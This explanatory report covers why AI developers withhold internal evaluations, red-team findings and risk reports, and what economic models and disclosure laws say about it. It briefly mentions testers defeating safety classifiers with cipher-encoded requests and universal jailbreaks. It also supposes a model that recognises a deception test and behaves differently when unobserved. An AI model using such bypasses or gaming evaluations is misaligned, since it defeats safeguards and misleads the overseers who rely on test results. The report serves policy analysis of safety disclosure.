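# Why companies keep internal evaluations, red-team results and strategy private, and what disclosure rules require

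## What do AI companies write down about their models, and who sees it?

Companies that build large AI models test them, write assessments of the dangers they find, and plan products around the results. They publish some of this material and keep the rest inside the company or share it with a few outsiders who have agreed to keep it confidential. Many industries do something similar, but AI companies have had only a few years to settle what they owe the public. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study for the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that the industry had not yet agreed on norms of transparency. They saw gaps in what companies tell the public about training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models once people use them.

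AI companies have no standard set of documents, and their names vary from company to company. Many of the known examples come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because it has described its own paperwork in some detail.

### From training to release

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to sell access to it. Its researchers start with internal evaluations, which are tests a company runs on its own model to measure its abilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. Each test produces a score, along with records of the tasks, the model's complete answers, its written reasoning and the settings of the run. The people who ran the test work with all of this material, but almost everyone else sees only a number or a chart.

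A company can have hundreds of test scores for a single model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) when it assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee.

A test score is hard to interpret without notes on how the testers got it. Anthropic (2026) admits on its web page of safety policy changes that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best work, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers, which may make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic recorded the shortcoming in an internal "Capability Report" and judged the likely error small.

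Companies also red-team their models, which means that staff or hired outsiders deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the company can fix the faults. A red-team report may contain a working attack, including the exact wording that got past the safeguards, and its most obvious readers are the engineers who have to fix the flaw. Government testers do some of this work too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers got past the filters in several ways, including requests written in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies then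 used the findings to strengthen the filters.

By this time the company's own engineers are probably using the model. Charnock and colleagues call this internal deployment when the work, such as writing training code or testing other models, shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure. Earlier authors used the term only for systems available to no one outside the company. The broader sense is more useful because it still covers a model that engineers keep using after customers get access. Internal deployment here means the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too.

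Specialists then assess the results in a risk memorandum, which sets out how the model might cause serious harm, what the tests indicate about each danger, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Some companies now publish a version of this document as a risk report, a written argument about how dangerous their models are. A risk report often exists in a full version and a public version with some passages redacted, or removed.

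Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how such a report is prepared and shared. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it. They then send the report, with the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees receive the final text unredacted, and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version. The public version may leave out more, for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, but Anthropic promises to mark every cut.

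One report can exist in several versions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with five passages that the public version lacks. They also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

The decision paper is harder to observe from outside. It presents the options to the people who decide whether to release the model, delay it, restrict it or add safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, executives normally decide and then inform the board. But the board and the trust must approve a risk report if the case for going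 ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to dangers that other developers' models already create.

The public usually learns the outcome of such a decision but seldom the disagreement before it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an exception. Anthropic had published criticisms by its own model, Claude, of the company's risk assessment. According to those criticisms, the decision to raise the stated level of risk "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, which lends the account some weight, but the papers in which those people argued remain internal.

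The business side keeps a product roadmap, which sets out the models and features the company plans to release, when, and at what price. A bad test result can change the plan, since a model that needs another month of safety work will miss its release date. Executives and product teams use the whole plan, while investors and large customers may hear an outline. Anthropic also maintains a separate "Frontier Safety Roadmap" that lists goals for reducing risk. It shares this document with all full-time employees and publishes a redacted version.

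On release day the company publishes a system card, which describes the model and summarises its tests. It is the only document in the sequence written for the public. Much of it condenses the internal results, but outsiders may contribute parts. For the Mythos 5.1 card, METR drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording.

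A system card accompanies a particular model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering all the models it has released plus any internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These reports must also explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that this lets Anthropic declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high while still deciding to proceed.

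All these papers build on a safety framework that the company wrote before it trained the model. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. Examples include the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) has since added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

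### Who usually reads each document

Practice varies between companies. The entries for the full risk report follow Anthropic's rules.

| Document | Team that wrote it | Other staff | Board | Contracted evaluators | Regulators | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test results | All | Some, by role | Summary | Selected results | Seldom | No | Selected scores |
| Red-team report | All | Those who fix the faults | Summary | Sometimes | Sometimes, as testers | No | Summary |
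| Full risk report | All | At least 200 people; lightly redacted for most others | All | Private version, for some reviews | Summaries, under some laws | Public version | Public version |
| Decision paper | All | Few | Often | Seldom | Seldom | No | Outcome only |
| Product roadmap | All | Parts | All or most | No | No | Outline | Announcements |
| System card and safety framework | All | All | All | All | All | All | All |

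Staff within a company may not all have the same access. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan for several clearance levels and role-based permissions to restrict access to material that included training techniques. An outside reviewer can see more than an ordinary employee. When Anthropic commissions a full external review under its policy, it may redact the reviewer's copy only where the law prohibits disclosure or where it needs to protect its own legal rights.

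### The default rule

Neither American nor European law imposes a general duty on companies to publish what they know. A company that learns something unfavorable about its own product may keep it private unless a statute, a contract, a court order or the company's own earlier statements require it to disclose the information.

Legislatures have created many disclosure duties, each for a particular subject. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the US road-safety regulator. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus and give it to investors; in the US, the prospectus is part of a filing called Form S-1. Much of securities law depends on whether information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. EU law also requires listed companies to publish price-sensitive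 inside information promptly, with some room for delay. This duty is broad, but it still comes from a statute and applies to a defined class of companies.

California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for model reports that describe how a company uses a model, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither text specifies which facts about internal deployment a company should disclose or make public.

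A contract can require a company to share its files with one party and nobody else. A venture fund may negotiate for regular financial reports before it invests, and an evaluator may negotiate for test scores. The same agreement often requires the recipient to keep the information confidential.

AI companies can also be forced to share internal records during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. Privilege is a legal right to withhold certain communications, chiefly those with lawyers. Documents shared in discovery do not automatically become public, because a judge can order both sides to keep them confidential.

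The company's own statements are the least obvious source of a duty to disclose. If a developer announces that its model passed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, but leaves out that the model failed a harder version a week later, the announcement is accurate but is still a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because it omits a fact needed to understand it correctly. If the developer had never mentioned biology, and nothing else it said had created a false impression, its silence would be a pure omission, meaning silence that doesn't make anything the company has said misleading. The legal position can be quite different in the two cases, even though the missing fact is the same.

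### What "non-public" can mean

The word "non-public" covers documents in very different situations. Some stay entirely inside the company. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new data retention rules could improve its safeguards, but the announcement included none of the findings.

Companies share other material with outsiders under confidentiality agreements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. It then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could reveal.

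These agreements also help the company keep legal protection for its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a company that showed its methods to visitors without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection. The agreement matters even more for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

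How much of an evaluator's evidence becomes public varies, even within one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal text of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. Anthropic also gave METR the private version of the report, along with extensive other data, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of it. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

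Companies also share some unpublished documents with regulators and government testers, so an official may have a quarterly risk summary that no journalist or customer has read. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries of internal deployment and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties.

Some documents are private only for a while. Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. METR completed its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published them 47 days later, on 9 November (METR, 2026). Four days before publication, the same version of the model had appeared in METR's assessment of Anthropic under the label "Model 3 Early". A count of Anthropic's unpublished evaluations would have included those observations on 1 November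 but not on 10 November.

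## If silence looks suspicious, why does any company stay silent?

Customers and investors know that a company may keep a bad test result to itself, so they can assume that an unpublished result is bad. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone would lead almost every seller to publish. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Suppose AI companies differ in how safe their models are, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Each company knows its own value and can prove it for free. Buyers prefer safer models and, to keep the arithmetic simple, pay a price equal to the safety they expect. If every company stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5, the average. Any company above 0.5 would then earn more by publishing. Once those companies publish, the average among the silent ones drops to 0.25, so the companies between 0.25 and 0.5 publish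 too. This repeats until only a company at zero has no reason to publish.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that the buyer can see holds no more than 100 apples. The seller may label the box or leave it blank but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". A box without a label is probably empty. The seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, and so has the strongest motive to mislead, but still does best by telling the whole truth.

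Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. The buyer should respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which makes full disclosure the salesman's best choice. If markets worked like this, laws that require particular disclosures would add little to a law against lying.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

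- The seller knows the quality of the product, and buyers know that the seller knows.
- The seller can't lie, because buyers can check any statement afterwards at no cost.
- Publishing costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers can tell when something is missing. Milgrom's buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Buyers understand what they read, agree on which results are better, and draw the sceptical conclusion.

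### When publishing has a cost

Verrecchia's 1983 model dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Smith works through a simple version of it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides. Publishing costs a fixed amount, c, which might be the expense of checking a result or the sales lost to competitors who learn from it.

A company with safety x now earns x − c if it publishes. Suppose every company with safety below some threshold t stays silent. Their average safety is t/2, so buyers pay t/2 for a silent company's model. A company at the threshold earns the same whether or not it publishes, so t − c = t/2, and t = 2c.

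If the cost is 0.1, the lowest 20% of companies stay silent. If it is 0.3, the lowest 60% do, and at 0.5 or more no company publishes.

A company may therefore keep a fairly good safety test result private. If publishing costs 0.3, a company at 0.55 would be left with 0.25 after publishing, but buyers will pay it 0.3 if it stays silent, so it withholds its above-average result. Buyers are still right to value silent companies less, since their average is only 0.3, but they can't distinguish the company at 0.55 from one at 0.05.

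The option to publish doesn't help companies as a group. Their average price is 0.5 whatever they disclose, so the money they spend on disclosure is a loss. When disclosure costs 0.1, 80% of companies pay for it, and companies lose 0.08 on average. Smith points out that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to publish. The public may still benefit from disclosure. If a competitor copies a safeguard from a published report, the company that published it may lose an advantage, but the competitor's customers get a safer model.

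Noisy tests make silence more common. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises a later paper by Verrecchia (1990), in which more precise information lowers the threshold for publishing because withholding it does the company more harm. In the uniform example, suppose a test is so noisy that a result can move buyers' estimates only between 0.25 and 0.75, with every estimate in that range equally likely. The threshold is then 0.25 + 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps 40% of companies silent instead of 20%.

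The cost of disclosure can also fall over time. Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper that information may become less useful to competitors as it ages, which could explain why companies release some figures late. If the cost fell from 0.3 to 0.1 over a year, companies between 0.2 and 0.6 would publish during that year. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar delay for AI. Developers would first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to the public ones, and tell everyone else a little later.

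### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

Managers may also withhold information that competitors couldn't use, such as forecasts of annual earnings. Dye (1985) gives one reason in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Outsiders don't know whether a manager has anything to report, so a company with a bad result can pass for a company with no result.

Let p be the chance that a company has run the test and has a result. Publishing is free again. Companies without a result have no way to prove it, and their average safety is 0.5. Companies with a result below some threshold t stay silent, and their average is t/2. The price of silence is the average over both groups, weighted by their size:

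[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

At the threshold this price equals t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)², so t/(1 − t) = √(1 − p), and

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

The same algebra shows that the share of companies that stay silent is √(1 − p). From that, we can calculate what share of the silent companies are hiding something.

| Chance that a company has a result | It stays silent if the result is below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
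|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When only half of companies run a test, most of the silent ones have no bad result to hide, and readers can't tell which ones do. When 90% run it, about two thirds of the silent ones are concealing a result below 0.24. So how suspicious a missing safety result looks depends heavily on how common the test is. Charnock and colleagues report that developers routinely publish scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of research and programming ability, when they release a leading model. A missing score on one of those should worry a reader much more than a missing score on a test that few developers run.

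In Dye's model, the threshold for publishing is always below the average, so a company with an above-average result always publishes it. If a company turns out to have withheld such a result, the cost of disclosure explains its silence better than outsiders' uncertainty does.

Even when everyone knows a company ran a test, it can stay silent about a bad result because outsiders don't know whether the test was conclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test sometimes gives an inconclusive result. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, and buyers can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. AI companies have many opportunities to do the same, since a team can often find a reason to doubt a bad score.

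Buyers could ask a company whether it ran a test and got bad results. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, observe that if the law required a truthful answer, this question would make voluntary disclosure compulsory. A right to withhold results therefore does little for a company unless it can also decline to say whether it has any to withhold.

Companies with many results can also publish a selection. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. The buyer can correct for the selection in this way because the buyer knows how many observations there are. Suppose a company runs 100 independent tests with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishes the best ten. Those ten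 will average about 0.95, though the average of all 100 is 0.5. Readers can correct for this if they know about the other 90 tests, but not if they think the company ran only ten. The number of tests behind a system card therefore matters, since a company may have hundreds of scores to choose from.

### Does competition make companies more secretive?

Competition can make disclosure more damaging to a company, but it doesn't always. Smith distinguishes two kinds of good news. If a company has cut its own production costs, the news may discourage competitors, so the company wants to announce it. If it has found that demand for a type of product is higher than expected, the news may attract competitors, so it has a reason to keep quiet. A strong AI test result may discourage competitors by showing that one company is far ahead, or attract them by showing that an approach works.

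A company that wants to keep new competitors out may be more willing to disclose bad news than good news. Darrough and Stoughton (1990) modelled an established company facing one possible entrant. When the entrant is likely to enter anyway, the established company discloses everything, because it has little to lose in the product market and still wants to impress investors. When entry is expensive or the market looks poor, the entrant's decision can depend on what the company reveals, so the company may withhold good news.

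Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) tested the effect of competition with transcripts of conference calls, on which managers take questions from financial analysts. They used linguistic analysis to find replies that didn't answer the question. About 11% of questions got no answer, and managers were less forthcoming when their companies faced more intense competition. Smith adds that the questions managers refused to answer included ones about amounts of money, places and times, details a competitor could use.

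Managers usually know such details, so Dye's explanation for silence is unlikely to apply here. But the study can't prove that competition caused the refusals, because analysts may ask more sensitive questions in competitive industries.

Berger and Hann (2007) studied companies that publish their total profit but withhold the profits of separate divisions. Managers can see the breakdown in internal accounts, so ignorance is again an unlikely excuse. Berger and Hann attribute the withholding partly to competition and partly to "agency costs", which arise when managers serve their own interests at shareholders' expense. A manager may hide a weak division because competitors would exploit the information, or because shareholders would ask why the company still owns it. An AI company that cites "competitive reasons" for not publishing could likewise have either motive.

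Companies also volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain, as Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) found when they fitted voluntary disclosure models to managers' forecasts of company results. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, fear being sued for delay, or hope to influence competitors. None of these motives appears in the basic models, where managers care only about today's share price.

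### Can a duty to publish reduce testing?

Making companies publish everything they find is an incomplete remedy for hiding bad results, because companies also decide what to look for.

In the example where half of companies have a result, a company that runs the test publishes any result above 0.41 and otherwise stays silent and earns 0.41. On average it earns about 0.59. A company that doesn't test earns 0.41, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. A company will therefore pay up to about 0.17 for the test.

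If the law requires companies to publish every result and they obey, the silent companies must be untested, so buyers no longer suspect them and pay them 0.5. A bad result now lowers a company's price by as much as a good one raises it, so a company that tests also earns 0.5 on average and gains nothing from the test.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyse a fuller model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, where customers differ in how much they value the product and the company adjusts its price after a test. Testing still benefits a company that must publish the results, but always less than it would under voluntary disclosure. If the demand curve is a straight line, a company that must publish gains exactly half of what the test is worth to society, so it tests too little.

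The freedom to stay silent therefore leads companies to test more, but the public learns only the good results of the extra tests. Buyers also become too suspicious of companies that haven't tested at all. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better overall, and say that they could not find a simple condition for telling which.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had been more favourable to requiring sellers to disclose. In that model, voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation. This can happen in the simplified example above because every model gets sold whatever the result, so the test only changes who gets a high price. Companies spend up to 0.17 each on information that improves nothing. The two analyses differ on whether sellers with no duty to disclose would investigate too much or too little,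 which depends on what people can do with the findings.

AI engineers can often use the findings to fix the model, which makes the extra testing more valuable than in either analysis. Bar-Gill and Porat consider sellers who can improve what they are selling before the sale. Voluntary disclosure can be the better rule if it leads those sellers to investigate more and make repairs, even though buyers never hear about the faults. Red-teaming fits this case well if the company makes the repairs.

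Bar-Gill and Porat also consider sellers who suspect a problem before they investigate. In their example, a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years suspects there is water under the foundations. If the law requires the owner to show buyers any surveyor's report, the owner may not hire a surveyor and hope buyers assume the owner has no such suspicion. An AI team that suspects its model would fail a biological weapons test has a similar reason to postpone the test or run an easy version. Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage these kinds of investigation.

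A duty to test removes much of this problem. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should also make them publish what they find. But testing laws are narrow in practice. Regulators don't know enough about each product to specify every useful test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and not to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of set intensity for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

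The gap is probably wider for AI, because how much effort a company puts into a test matters as much as what it tests for. A company can run a test and still learn too little from it, as Anthropic's admission about its 2024 tests suggests. A law that specified which dangers to test for, but not how much effort to put in, would still allow weak tests.

A duty to test can encourage publication without requiring it. If everyone knows that a company has a result, then p, the probability of its having one in Dye's model, equals 1, and the threshold below which it withholds results falls to zero. Buyers will then assume the worst about a silent company unless the cost of publishing explains its silence.

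Heavier penalties for hiding results may lead companies to disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or getting caught is more likely, plausibly because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they expect compensation for anything the seller hid.

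In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if a company must fully compensate customers for every injury, whether or not it was careless, customers no longer care about the risk, so a duty to publish doesn't change what they buy. The company still wants to know the risk because it pays for the injuries. This depends on full compensation, which no AI company could promise after a catastrophe.

### Where AI tests fit the models badly

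Grossman's argument works best for facts like the number of oranges in a box or the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check after the sale. Grossman contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to verify, and a full account of the doctor's research, which a patient might need years of medical training to follow. AI test results have some of both problems. "The model passed our safety tests" is vague, and the evidence needed to make it precise could include thousands of model answers that only a specialist can assess.

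Readers who have the evidence may still be unable to repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues say that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, and that their results depend on careful choices of method. Bommasani and colleagues say that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. If two companies run the same test with different settings, the better model may get the lower score, and a company with a good result can't use it to stand out. Buyers then have less reason to punish companies that publish nothing. Bommasani and colleagues recommend independent checks on safety claims, which would help restore the pressure to disclose.

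The models also work only if everyone agrees on what counts as good news. That is easy with apples, but a high score on a hacking test may please a customer who wants to find flaws in their own software and alarm a regulator. Silence about that score can't look equally bad to both, and the company may have reason to show the result to only one of them.

Even an expert, sceptical customer may put little pressure on a company to publish. In these models, buyers pay less for a risky product because they expect to bear the harm themselves. If a company hasn't published its biological weapons tests, a business buying its coding assistant has little reason to pay less, since most of the people at risk from such weapons are not the company's customers.

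## Which results would help attackers or competitors if published?

Verrecchia's model treats the cost of publishing as a single number. When AI companies explain why they withhold a result, they usually say that publishing it would help someone attack people or computer systems, or would help a competitor. An attack would mostly hurt people outside the company, so a government may also want the result withheld, whereas competition hurts the company itself and may even benefit customers.

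### Chemical and biological tests

When a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the test questions show which steps specialists consider difficult. The answer key may come close to a set of instructions, because graders need to know exactly what a correct answer contains. The model's best answers may too. Publishing only the final score, such as 62%, would not give an attacker any of this information.

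Researchers use the term information hazard for true information that could help someone cause harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its examples of information hazards include detailed accounts of how to acquire chemical or biological weapons and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

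Publishing only a score can still carry some risk, because it may draw attention to an idea. If a company announces that its model is unusually good at one stage of making a weapon, would-be attackers learn what to ask the model about. Governments also learn what to prepare for, so the company has to weigh that benefit against the risk.

Redaction can remove most of the danger from a test question. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample question and blacked out the pathogen and every laboratory step. They kept the format of the task, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. A reader can still tell that the model had to produce a long specialist procedure and not just recall a fact.

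If even that would reveal too much, they recommend that the company give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. A company that does this loses no marks under the standard. The public still has to trust someone's account of the details, but no longer only the company's.

### Test questions that a model could memorise

Harmless test questions can also lose their value when a company publishes them. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a test's published questions and answers. If it does, the model's score on that test will partly reflect memorization, a problem researchers call contamination.

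Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions in a 100-question test without having seen them, but 30 of the 100 have leaked into its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score about 58 instead of 40, with 30 points from memory and 28 from the other 70 questions. A competitor could also train its model on the questions deliberately.

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, which may lead the company to add unnecessary safeguards. The mistake could be worse on a test of behaviour, because a model that has read about a test for deception might recognise it, behave well during it, and act differently elsewhere.

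Companies therefore have a good reason to keep some tests private, but outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers or irrelevant questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) argue in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that publishing one sample question would show readers what the test is like while keeping many of the benefits of privacy.

One example is a private test of bioweapons knowledge in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The card describes the test's subject, but not whether its questions call for simple facts or for planning and reasoning. Contamination, in which a later model memorises published questions, is a reason to hide most of a test, but not all of it. This test has 33 questions, so memorising one would raise a model's score by at most about three percentage points, and Anthropic could stop counting that question.

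### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

A published description of a software flaw helps attackers until the maker releases a fix and users install it. But if researchers never publish, the maker may delay the fix, and users won't know they are at risk. Many security researchers therefore tell the maker privately and set a deadline for publication.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a version of this rule in 2021. It normally gives the software's maker 90 days to release a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the technical details. If it doesn't, the team normally publishes after 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, allows 45 days by default.

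These deadlines work because the person who finds the flaw is independent of the company that has to fix it. When an AI company's own red team finds a way around its safeguards, nobody outside knows about it, so the company can decide when the repair is good enough or leave the flaw unmentioned indefinitely.

The right delay also depends on how the model reaches its users. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can update a filter for everyone at once, so a few weeks of secrecy may be enough. If people have downloaded the model, the company can't repair their copies. The delay is even harder to set when a flaw affects several companies' models, because a company that has fixed its own model could expose its competitors' users by publishing.

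### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The most prominent recent case of delayed disclosure concerns the cryptography that protects internet traffic. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's "post-quantum" standards, which are newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

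The companies did not name the affected methods, explain how they found the weaknesses, or give exact dates for the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. These precautions matter because others may try to steal an unpublished attack, and US intelligence officials feared that China might do so, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei adds that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that their private talks with the government had begun in the summer.

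Anthropic had published other cryptographic results that year. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November the company released findings about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic showed the findings to outside cryptographers and the US government before releasing them. Anthropic said the findings had no practical consequences for current security systems.

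Anthropic withheld the findings that affected systems in use, which supports the security explanation. A company that mainly wanted to impress investors would have had reason to announce a weakness in widely used encryption, and one that mainly wanted to hide its research methods from competitors would have published less in July and November.

The usual deadlines are too short for this case. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected methods wherever they use them, and most would not be ready until long after a 90-day delay ended. An executive order from June gave US government agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for parts of the work on their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027.

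Secrecy may not last that long either. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so other laboratories may find them too. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports withholding details while people assess a discovery and prepare defences, but opposes slowing the research.

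VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, has since disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Even a short delay in publishing an attack on encryption has some value. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Replacing the encryption won't protect messages already copied, so their safety depends on how long the attack remains unknown or impractical.

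Withholding details also leaves outsiders to guess. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, named no affected method in its statement, and that the experts who know more are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. One prominent cryptographic engineer inferred the likely target from the list of methods the NSA told operators to remove, although the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had weakened them. A former NSA official warned that people were reading too much into the advice.

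If the engineer's inference is right, skilled attackers could have made it too, while ordinary operators still don't know which systems to replace first. Soghoian fears they will rush the work and cause outages. Naming the affected methods while keeping the attack secret would help operators set priorities, but attackers would also learn where to concentrate. Because only a few methods are widely used, that information may help a well-funded attacker less than it helps a company planning years of upgrades.

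### What counts as a trade secret

When a company says a result would help competitors, it often calls the result a trade secret. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two main conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

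The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive likewise requires that information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information neither generally know it nor have ready access to it.

Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection, which depends on secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over data that a pesticide maker had submitted to a US regulator, the Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. Deleting the document doesn't restore the secret. By contrast, an inventor who patents an invention publishes it and gets a temporary right to stop others from using it.

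When a company publishes a result, it loses protection only for what readers can learn from the publication. If a system card gives a score of 62% on a private hacking test, the score is no longer secret, but the test questions and the software used to run them may still be. Publishing a summary can therefore harm the company much less than publishing the full record.

Neither law prevents competitors from discovering the same thing independently or studying a product they have lawfully obtained. Once a model is on sale, a competitor can usually run public benchmarks on it, so the company will struggle to argue that the scores are secret. The company has a stronger argument if only its own staff can use the model.

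Results from failed experiments can also help competitors. The official comments on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state trade secret laws, say that expensive research proving that a process won't work could be very valuable to a competitor. If an AI company spent months on a safety method that failed, publishing that result could save its competitors from spending months on it too.

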